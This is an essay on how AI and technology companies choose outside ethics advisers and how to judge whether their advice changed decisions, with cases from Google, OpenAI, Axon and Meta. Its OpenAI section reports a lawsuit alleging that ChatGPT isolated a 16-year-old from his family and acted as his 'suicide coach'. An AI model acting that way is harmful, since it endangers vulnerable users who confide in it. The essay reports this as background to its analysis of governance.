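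Suppose a developer is considering whether its chatbot should alert parents when it judges that their teenager is in danger. A moral philosopher may notice that the company's argument for the alerts would also justify showing parents conversations it has promised to keep private. A child psychologist is more likely to know whether teenagers stop confiding in anyone once they expect an adult to find out. A teenager whose parents are the danger doesn't need a degree to object on her own behalf. If the company mainly wants to test its argument, it should recruit philosophers. If it wants to predict what the feature will do, it needs clinicians, and if it wants teenagers to accept the decision as fair, it should let them choose some of the advisers.

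A company can assess a philosopher's argument by working through it, and a clinician by reviewing their training and past work. But appointing someone does not give them standing to speak for a group. A 16-year-old appointed by the company may be a good adviser, but other teenagers did not ask her to represent them. A panel with general expertise can also lack the specific expertise it most needs. OpenAI's well-being council, for example, had mental-health researchers but no suicide-prevention specialist.

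### The argument that ethicists give better advice

For part of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that their training gave them any special claim to be heard on moral questions. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, quotes C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. Singer challenged both men in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). The argument runs roughly like this:

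1. Many moral questions need working out. Someone has to gather the facts, decide which of them matter, weigh them and watch for bias.
2. People with more time for this work, and more skill at it, usually reach better answers.
3. Moral philosophers have more time for it, and their training gives them a better grasp of moral concepts and of the logic of moral argument.
4. So moral philosophers usually reach better answers than other people do.

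An ethicist can be useful even if there are no better answers to reach, as Ayer would have held, because people's moral beliefs can conflict. In Singer's best-known example, most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet do not condemn those who fail to save a child abroad at a similar cost. Someone who accepts that these beliefs conflict can give up either one. An ethicist could likewise show a developer that it defends one feature by appealing to users' freedom to take risks and another on grounds that override that freedom, but the company would still have to decide which position to drop.

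Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends the claim that people with more time and skill reach better moral answers by comparing a person with her later self. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may spend weeks reading, looking for bias in her thinking and talking to people she respects. She expects this to make her judgment more reliable, or there would be no point in doing it. Moral philosophers do the same work on moral questions generally, with better training, knowledge of what others have written and colleagues who point out their mistakes. Lohmar argues that if the preparation makes her more reliable than she was, it should make them more reliable than the average person.

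Lohmar concludes that people should at least reconsider their view when a philosopher disagrees with them, but does not conclude that philosophers are as reliable as doctors or engineers, or that everyone else must defer to them.

However, comparing a philosopher with the average person overstates the advantage the philosopher would have as an adviser to a company. Staff who have worked on a product for a year have also had time to think about it, and they know far more about how it behaves. On a narrow question, the philosopher may be less prepared than they are. The philosopher's remaining advantages are training in argument and, if the company has chosen well, a smaller personal stake in the launch.

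### Archard's denial and Gordon's reply

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several familiar reasons for doubting that moral expertise exists. Philosophers disagree sharply with one another, nobody has a clear way to identify the experts, there may be no moral truth for them to know, and ordinary people do not follow their advice. Archard finds none of these convincing, and offers a different argument:

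1. Modern moral philosophers treat even a fully developed moral theory as resting on common-sense morality, the basic precepts by which people run their lives.
2. Ordinary people already have command of those precepts.
3. So philosophers have no expertise about the basis of morality that ordinary people lack.

Archard concedes that philosophers may have some limited expertise, since only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements. But he thinks they still should not want others to defer to them, because deference would be hard to reconcile with personal autonomy and democracy.

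Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, concludes that the argument from common-sense morality fails. The argument's most vulnerable step is inferring equal ability from a shared starting point. Native speakers all know when a sentence sounds wrong, but few can state the rule it breaks. Reasoning can also change the starting point. Singer gives the example of Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who examined common-sense morality in detail and concluded that it needed utilitarianism to support and supplement it. Someone who knew only the ordinary precepts would probably not have reached that conclusion.

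Archard's worry about deference is harder to answer, though it applies less to an adviser than to a body that makes binding decisions. An adviser who gives reasons is only asking the company to consider them. But if the public hears only that the company consulted ethicists, it cannot examine their reasons. The company is then in effect asking the public to defer both to the ethicists and to the company's account of what they said.

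Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, think that the debate over moral expertise has stalled because of a poor understanding of expertise. They base their account on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. If they are right, a nurse who has sat with many frightened patients may know something about how a chatbot should talk to such a patient, but be unable to set out that knowledge as an argument. A company that selects advisers for their skill in debate will tend to miss people like her.

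### Do ethicists' judgements hold steady?

If training made moral judgement more reliable, it should protect ethicists from irrelevant influences, such as the order in which they read two cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this on professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics.

They used several pairs of cases, including two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the "push" version, the bystander saves the five by pushing a heavy person into the trolley's path. Each participant rated both actions. The table shows the share of participants who rated the two actions as morally equivalent, based on figures in Schwitzgebel (2011).

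| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The 91 people in the last row are a subgroup of the philosophers. Opinions about pushing were fairly stable, but people who had just read the push case tended to judge the switch case more harshly, to match their judgment of pushing. Philosophers were as susceptible to this as everyone else.

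The order of the cases also seemed to affect whether the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 62% of those who had read the switch case first endorsed it, against 46% of those who had read the push case first. They appeared to be adjusting the principle to fit their judgments about the cases, which the order had influenced.

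In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To give participants more opportunity to use their expertise, they told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first trolley case rose from 49 seconds to 98.

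The order of the cases still affected the ratings. Across all participants, 24% rated push and switch as equivalent when they read the switch case first, and 45% when they read it second. The effect was no smaller among participants who had philosophical training, were told to reflect, were familiar with the problem, claimed expertise on it or reported having held a stable opinion beforehand. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equivalent ratings was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, though that group was small.

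Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and the choice is between a programme that is certain to save 200 of them and one that has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The share of the philosophers who took the gamble in such choices was 79% when the experimenters described the outcomes by the number who would die, and 32% when they described the same outcomes by the number saved.

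The follow-up did not reproduce the effect of order on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, so that part of the 2012 result is doubtful. Schwitzgebel also discusses one objection to the central finding, from the philosopher Regina Rini, who asks why people familiar with the trolley problem did not just remember what they thought of it. Perhaps those whose answers changed with the order had never settled on a view, while those who rely on such judgements in their work were steadier. The follow-up counts against this, since people who reported stable opinions were no less affected by order, but Rini replies that professionals may not like to admit on a questionnaire that their views are unstable.

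In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five other biases. The philosophers were again swayed by whether outcomes were described in terms of people being saved or people dying. They seemed to resist a simpler change of wording that affected laypeople, but the researchers conceded that a stricter statistical test would put this advantage in doubt.

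These experiments are a good reason not to ask an ethicist for a quick verdict on a case, but they are much weaker evidence about advice that follows real deliberation. The participants worked alone, for a minute or two, on a few sentences of text. A panel may read for weeks, argue and redraft its opinion. Lohmar expects these activities to improve judgement, but neither of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies tested them.

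The results do suggest that a panel should be careful about its briefing papers. The company usually writes them, so it decides which case comes first and whether to say that a filter "stops 95% of harmful requests" or "lets 5% through". Those choices could steer honest advisers without the company telling them anything false, and perhaps without it meaning to. A panel could give half its members the cases in reverse order and collect written judgements before anyone speaks. If the two halves disagreed, the members would have reason to suspect the presentation had influenced them.

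### Google's 2019 advisory council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is the best-known case of a dispute about who should advise an AI company. Google had adopted AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, in which it supplied AI to the US Air Force for analysing drone imagery. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to consider the hardest questions that arose under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

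The council had eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in psychology and AI
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of digital ethics
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a company working on automation in defence and energy
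- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing and music technology

The council's members were to meet four times in 2019. Their positions were unpaid, according to Futurism. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) reported that Walker told the launch audience the council would have no set agenda and no veto over projects, but that its reports would "help keep us honest".

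Objections began at once. Critics thought it tone-deaf to appoint Gibbens, whose company made autonomous systems for the defence industry, so soon after the Maven protests. James drew much more anger because her organisation, the Heritage Foundation, opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against protections for LGBTQ people. Acquisti announced on 30 March that he would not join the council, saying it was not the right forum for him.

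Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter demanding that Google remove James. The letter argued that Google should instead put "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making" (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*). By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Common Dreams (2019) reported that the count eventually reached nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders. One of the employees behind the letter told MIT Technology Review that when AI fails, it fails for the same groups that the Heritage Foundation's policies already aim to harm. Some systems misidentify transgender people.

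On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, which had never met. Walker's page now carries a note that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that Google will find other ways of getting outside opinions.

In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob". James, who had been among the first black pupils at a white school in Virginia, rejected the charge of bigotry. She wrote that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views.

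### Why the council failed

The immediate cause of the council's failure was its membership. The letter asked Google to remove one member, James, without whom there would probably have been no petition on that scale. But replacing James might not have saved the council. Critics had also objected to Gibbens, and having no conservative on the council would have strengthened the complaint, which James repeats, that Google treats conservatives unfairly.

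The deeper problem seems to have been how Google chose the members. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, reports that Google told her it wanted people who knew things it did not, differed widely from one another, and would speak bluntly but also listen and change their minds. It did not intend any member to represent a particular class of people. These are sensible criteria for finding people to criticise a draft policy, but none of them concerns a person's standing to give ethical advice.

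Nearly everyone else judged the appointments as if they gave the members standing. James accepted the invitation as "a conservative leader" and took it as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly. The employees asked why a conservative think tank had a seat when the people its policies affected did not. Walker's announcement had said that members would speak only for themselves, but Google had chosen them in private and did not explain what each was meant to contribute. Even Bryson learned who the other members were only late in the process. If Google had asked for nominations or shown its staff a shortlist, it would probably have heard the objections while it could still change the list.

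The lack of a defined task made the choices harder to defend. The Japan Times (2019) quoted Walker as wanting to sit down with the council "and see what agenda they want to set". Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, lists authoritarian uses of AI, unequal outcomes from algorithms and military work among the issues for the council. That was a lot to cover in four planned meetings.

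The council did have a first task, though Google had not publicised it. Bryson expected to spend a full day testing a proposed policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of the time Google had asked of her. If Google had announced that task first, it could have used it to explain each appointment. Gibbens might have known how armed forces would use the technology, although her company's business could also have given her a stake in the policy. People whom face recognition misidentifies would have had an obvious claim to a seat. It is less clear what James would have added on this subject that another policy expert could not.

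Bryson, by contrast, thinks Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted, that the council would have given excellent criticism of Google's policy, and that disadvantaged communities were less safe without it. She also stresses that it was never an ethics board and that its members did not all need to know about ethics. She may be right about the advice, since a council can be good at finding faults in a policy without representing anyone. But Google had presented the council as help with responsible AI, and people who have no say in a company's decisions will reasonably ask who is speaking for them.

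Piper's report, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a better board would meet more often, involve more stakeholders, and publish specific recommendations, to which Google would reply. Publishing recommendations would also have let outsiders judge the members by their work. During the council's nine days, outsiders could judge them only by their names and past records.

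### Which traditions a company consults

Anthropic's dialogues with religious and philosophical thinkers raise the problem of representation on a larger scale, since Claude's users include followers of every major religion and people with none. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, questions what companies expect to get from such meetings. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press article from October, he objects to the common view of religion as a rule book. That view suits religions built around scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that looks for moral principles to extract will tend to favour those religions and will distort others, especially those in which ritual or relationships matter more and whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

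The article also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Someone would have to choose the weights, and weighting traditions by number of followers would give different results from weighting them equally. An average can also be a position that nobody holds. For example, if one tradition requires a doctor to tell a dying patient the truth and another lets the family decide, telling the patient half the truth satisfies neither tradition.

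Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any single tradition. That is a reasonable reply to the fear that Claude will become, say, a Catholic chatbot, but it does not fully answer Keane's objection. A model could avoid following any one tradition and still lean towards several similar ones. Consulting more groups will not correct this distortion if the company asks each of them for the same kind of thing.

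People who attended the meetings think better of them than this might suggest. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who went to one with Christians of several denominations, found Anthropic's engagement with religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies she had talked to. She compared the company's culture to that of a good college campus. Her account suggests the discussion was good, but a seminar suits people who are used to arguing from their tradition and may suit others less. Anthropic has not listed the traditions it consulted, so outsiders cannot check whether the selection leans the way Keane fears.

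## How to tell whether advice changed a decision

A well-chosen panel can give sound advice without changing what a company does. The panel's counterfactual influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the advice. Companies rarely publish anything about this influence. They more often announce that they consulted experts, which doesn't show whether the advice changed a decision.

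Advice changed a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. Suppose a panel urges a developer to delay a voice feature by a month, and the feature comes out a month late. If the engineers were already a month behind, the panel had no influence. If the developer instead launches on time and users suffer the harm the panel predicted, the panel was right but did not affect the launch. If the developer launches on time but adds a warning it would otherwise have left out, the panel had some influence even though it didn't get the delay.

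Probabilities give a more exact definition of influence. If the company has a 60% chance of delaying without the advice and a 75% chance with it, the panel's influence on the delay is 15 percentage points, whatever the company ends up doing. Influence can also be negative, since a panel's polite comments may give executives the confidence to launch something they would otherwise have held back.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without advice, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best evidence is a dated record of what the company planned before it asked for advice. DeepMind's account of AlphaFold comes close, because it describes how experts talked the company out of its plan to leave out low-confidence predictions. Without such a record, the order of events can rule out some explanations, since advice cannot cause a delay that came before it. It also helps to know whether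 the details of the change match the advice, and how the company treated similar products without advice.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his loved ones and become his suicide coach (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI.

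A week later, OpenAI announced that it would introduce parental controls within a month. It also disclosed that it had begun convening a council of experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction earlier that year. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

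On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children, before and after deployment. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement (FTC, 2025). The FTC was using its power to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so it did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

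If OpenAI's dates are right, it was talking to these experts before the lawsuit and the inquiry, so neither prompted those talks. But both may well have led OpenAI to make the arrangement formal and public that autumn.

OpenAI presented the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It had eight members, most of whom study how technology affects mental health:

- David Bickham, who researches young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital
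- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, a non-profit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who also creates digital games for mental health
- Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist at Stanford University
- David Mohr, who studies technological treatments for depression and anxiety at Northwestern University
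- Andrew Przybylski, who studies video games, social media and well-being at the University of Oxford
- Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation in California

In its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI repeated that it remained responsible for its decisions. As an example of the advice so far, it said it had asked individual council members, while developing the parental controls, which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager seemed to be in distress. The company said the members' feedback shaped the tone of these messages so that teenagers and their families would find them caring and respectful.

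This is a believable but small claim of influence. Psychologists know more than software engineers about how a frightened parent will read an alert, and kinder wording is easy to adopt. But OpenAI did not publish an earlier draft of the messages, so outsiders cannot tell how much the wording changed. The example also concerns how to build the controls, not whether to have them.

### The objection to adult mode

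Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, a feature that became known as adult mode. He said OpenAI had been strict because of worries about unhealthy attachment to AI and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". When critics including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the plan to film ratings, which keep some films from children and let adults choose.

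The council had held its first session in person the week before. It probably had no advance notice, because Altman had not warned even OpenAI's own employees. Some employees were frustrated by the timing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature's progress, and all its members objected. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could make users emotionally dependent on it, and that minors would find ways to get access to it. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

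OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite their concerns, so the January meeting looks more like a briefing than a consultation. The company planned to limit adult mode to text at first, with no erotic images, voice or video. If the council suggested that limit, it influenced the terms of the release, but it isn't clear from any account where the limit came from.

The launch had by then slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again without setting a new date, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company said the feature was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and the company confirmed it.

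### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI had at least four reasons to stop besides the council's objection, so the fact that the feature never launched doesn't by itself show that the advisers changed the decision.

One was the age check, which OpenAI planned to do by estimating a user's age from their behaviour. At one point the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across all of them would have let about 12 million through. Far fewer would have looked for erotica, but the feature would still not have been limited to adults. OpenAI answered that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

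The models were a second obstacle. Engineers had trained them for years to avoid sexual content and found it hard to reverse this selectively. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Employees had also objected, some because they doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reported that a senior employee had left over the issue and told the Financial Times that AI should not replace friends or family. In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and had raised concerns about the plan. TechRadar notes that the company attributed her dismissal to an unrelated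 allegation, which she called "absolutely false".

Investors also objected that OpenAI would be taking a large risk to its reputation for a "relatively small upside". xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently caused an international scandal by generating fake nude images of real people, including children. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and that same week it told investors that they were among the main risks to its business. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

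Their preferences also fitted a wider change of strategy. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, and said it wanted to drop such "side quests" to concentrate on productivity tools like coding assistants. OpenAI gave up a prominent consumer product and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney for commercial reasons, so it could easily have shelved adult mode, which was less valuable and more embarrassing, for the same reasons.

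The order of events also makes it less likely that the council changed the decision. The first delay came before the January objection, so the objection did not cause it. After hearing the objection, OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months. The AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributes the pushback to staff and investors and does not mention the council.

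The best evidence that the council influenced the decision is that the reason OpenAI gave for stopping overlapped with the council's main worry, emotional dependence. The company said there was too little "empirical evidence" and that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. But employees shared the worry about dependence, and Altman had mentioned unhealthy attachment when he announced the feature, so OpenAI did not need the council to point it out.

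The council may have had more effect once its objection became public. The Journal reported the objection in March, after OpenAI had postponed the feature but before the company dropped it. Investors already nervous about OpenAI's reputation could then read that its own advisers had used the words "suicide coach". No published account shows that this swayed any investor, but it is a more plausible route to influence than the January meeting, since OpenAI had already made its decision by then.

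OpenAI would probably have shelved adult mode in 2026 without the council. That does not make the advice irrelevant, because the counterfactual test gives odd answers when several causes are each strong enough on their own. If a door has two locks, neither makes a difference by itself, since the other would have kept the door shut. The investors' objections might also fail the test, if the technical problems would have been enough. In such cases it is better to ask what would have happened without several of the objections at once. If the investors had been enthusiastic and the age check reliable, the council's unanimous opinion would have been one of the few obstacles left, and OpenAI had already shown in January that it was willing to proceed despite it.

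The shelving did not fully prove the council right either. The age-check errors supported its fear about minors, but the members had predicted that teenagers would get around the protections, not that the system would let them through by mistake. The council's warning about dependence remains untested because nobody used the feature.

### What happened to adult mode and to the council

Adult mode has not come back. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

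OpenAI continued to credit the council in other announcements. In February 2026, a month after overriding the members' objection, it said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working closely with them and would soon introduce a "trusted contact" feature. When OpenAI launched the feature in May, it listed the council among those who had informed the work, along with its network of more than 260 physicians and the American Psychological Association. Because OpenAI credited so many contributors at once, readers cannot tell what any of them changed.

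The council has also shrunk. OpenAI's page about it now lists six members, without Johansen and Przybylski. The page still has its October 2025 date and the phrase "this initial group" for the people listed, so a new reader would think there had only ever been six.

Johansen joined OpenAI. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, August 2026) identifies Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. Johansen may have more say over ChatGPT in that job than any member of the council, but is no longer an external adviser.

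Przybylski's departure is harder to date. His current profile at the Oxford Internet Institute says that he advised the council "in 2025" and gives no reason for stopping. An earlier version describes him as a serving member and already lists a television appearance from 18 December 2025, so he may have left around the turn of the year, just before the January meeting. Engadget describes the objectors as a group of eight, but if he had already gone, there were at most seven. The vote would have been unanimous either way. The uncertainty shows how difficult it is to reconstruct who advised a company, and when, if the company edits its membership page without recording the change.

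### Axon: a vote, then a resignation

Axon's advisers left a clearer record than OpenAI's. In May 2022, Axon's AI Ethics Board voted 8 to 4 against a pilot of Project ION, a Taser weapon for drones and robots, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary of a report by the members who later resigned. One week after the mass shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon anyway. It planned for the weapon to be used in schools and other places where such attacks might happen, a use the board had never evaluated.

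Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned (some accounts put the board's size at eleven). They explained in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. For example, Axon decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, as the board had recommended.

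Axon halted the drone project within days of announcing it. Al-Sibai reports in *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* that the company was already pulling the plan when the ethics board resignations became public. But Rick Smith, the chief executive, knew about them, because his statement called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before he could address their technical questions. Smith also presented the announcement as the start of a public debate. Barry Friedman, who resigned from the board, told reporters that it was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

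The board's vote had not stopped the project, since Axon went ahead with a more ambitious version of it. The resignations probably contributed to the halt. There were fewer other possible causes than at OpenAI, because a few days left little time for engineering setbacks or a new strategy. The main one is the public reaction. The EFF (2022), a digital-rights group, thanked both the people who had protested on social media and the board members who had taken a stand. One of its lawyers had been on the board, so it had reason to notice both. The protest and the resignations reinforced each other, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

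The board's influence also seems to have been mostly on timing. The resigned members' later report described Axon as continuing its push for weaponised drones, and The Markup (2023) reported that the company had since bought a maker of military drones. An outsider would have judged the board's influence to be large in June 2022 but doubted that a year later.

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025 OpenAI formed a commission to advise on its philanthropy. The members were the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the political adviser Jack Oliver, and Robert Ross, who joined the well-being council later that year. Daniel Zingale, who had worked for several Californian administrations, coordinated the group. The commission had 90 days to report on how OpenAI's non-profit could better serve communities and public institutions.

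As The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* pointed out, that task avoided the real dispute over whether the non-profit or investors would control OpenAI's most advanced systems. The commission's July report still urged that the non-profit stay in control, and the non-profit kept control in OpenAI's restructuring that October.

The dates make it unlikely that the report caused this. OpenAI had already announced in May that the non-profit would keep control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said then that it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court over the restructuring, while the commission could only advise it. The commission's members may have been among the civic leaders who argued for this in the spring, and their report may have made it awkward for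 OpenAI to weaken its promise over the summer. But OpenAI would most likely have done the same without the commission, given what the attorneys general were asking for.

It is often hard to tell whether advice changed a decision when a regulator wanted the same thing, because the company complies with both at once and can credit whichever it prefers. A better test of the commission's influence would be a recommendation that the attorneys general had no interest in and that required OpenAI to give something up.

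### What adoption rates measure

Instead of arguing over single cases, one can count how many recommendations a company adopted. Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part".

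Meta's own figure counts its responses to recommendations, which can be refusals, rather than the recommendations it adopted. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. If the Board's 75% applied to all 326, Meta would have adopted about 245 at least partly, but this estimate combines the Board's rate with Meta's total.

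A company can say it adopted a recommendation "in part" even if it rejected the half that would have cost it money. For example, a board might tell a company to delay a feature and publish the test results, and the company might publish the results but launch the feature on time.

A more serious problem is that the rate depends on what the board chooses to ask for. Suppose a company adopts 90% of easy recommendations, and would have done 80% of those things anyway. It adopts only 15% of hard ones, and would have done none of them unprompted. Two boards each make 100 recommendations to this company. (The numbers are invented.)

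| | Cautious board | Ambitious board |
|---|---|---|
| Easy recommendations | 80 | 20 |
| Hard recommendations | 20 | 80 |
| Easy ones adopted | 72 | 18 |
| Hard ones adopted | 3 | 12 |
| Adoption rate | 75% | 30% |
| Adopted, but would have happened anyway | 64 | 16 |
| Changes due to the board | 11 | 14 |

The company treats both boards the same. The cautious board's adoption rate is two and a half times as high, but it changes less, and most of its changes are to things that hardly mattered to the company. A board that wanted to look successful could raise its rate by asking staff what they were already planning and recommending that. It could also raise its rate unintentionally, by learning over the years which requests the company readily accepts.

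A 75% rate is compatible with a great deal of influence or very little, so none of this shows that the Oversight Board has behaved like the cautious board. It would help to have a list that separates the recommendations Meta was already carrying out from those it had resisted, and that records what Meta would have to give up to follow each one.

The effects of particular recommendations are more informative. Turner reports that, following the Board's guidance, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government reported that the posts broke local law. Over a year, the rate at which users received notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, though new laws or Meta's own plans could have produced some of this change. The Board's binding decisions are easier to assess because Meta has already acted on the post when the case reaches the Board. If the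 Board overturns Meta's decision, the record contains both what the company chose and what it had to do instead.

Tallies also tend to leave out delay. According to an article carried by the MIT Media Lab, research on heavy ChatGPT users that the lab did with OpenAI and published in March 2025 gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The break reminder would be counted as adopted advice, even though the reports of harm seem to have prompted OpenAI to add it and some users went without it during those months.

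Adult mode would make a tally of accepted advice even more misleading. The council advised against the feature and OpenAI did not launch it, so a simple count would record the advice as taken. It would also give the objection the same weight as the feedback on the tone of messages to parents, where the members probably did have influence but the stakes were much lower.

### Experiments on taking advice

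Psychologists can measure influence directly because they can record a decision before the advice arrives. In the usual design, a participant estimates some quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of the advice is how far the participant moves, divided by how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

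Someone who first says 1850, hears 1900 from an adviser and settles on 1865 has moved 15 of the 50 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and 1 means adopting their answer.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, probably because they know the reasons for their own view and usually can't see the adviser's. This often makes their judgments somewhat less accurate than equal weighting would. If two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error. Giving the advice a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 still reduces the error by 42%, which is most of the benefit.

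A company making a deployment decision must either release or hold back, so a partial change in its estimate of the risk may not change the decision. In the earlier example with a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, releasing is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Suppose the company puts that chance at 10% and its adviser puts it at 50%. If the company gives the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.3, it revises its own to 22% and releases. With equal weights, it would have revised it to 30% and held back. So executives can truthfully say that the advice changed their thinking, even though it had no effect on the release.

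Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that participants formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. This is a problem for advisers who warn about rare harms. In the earlier example, half of the good adviser's warnings were wrong, and a company that reacted like these participants might stop listening to her after the first one or two false alarms.

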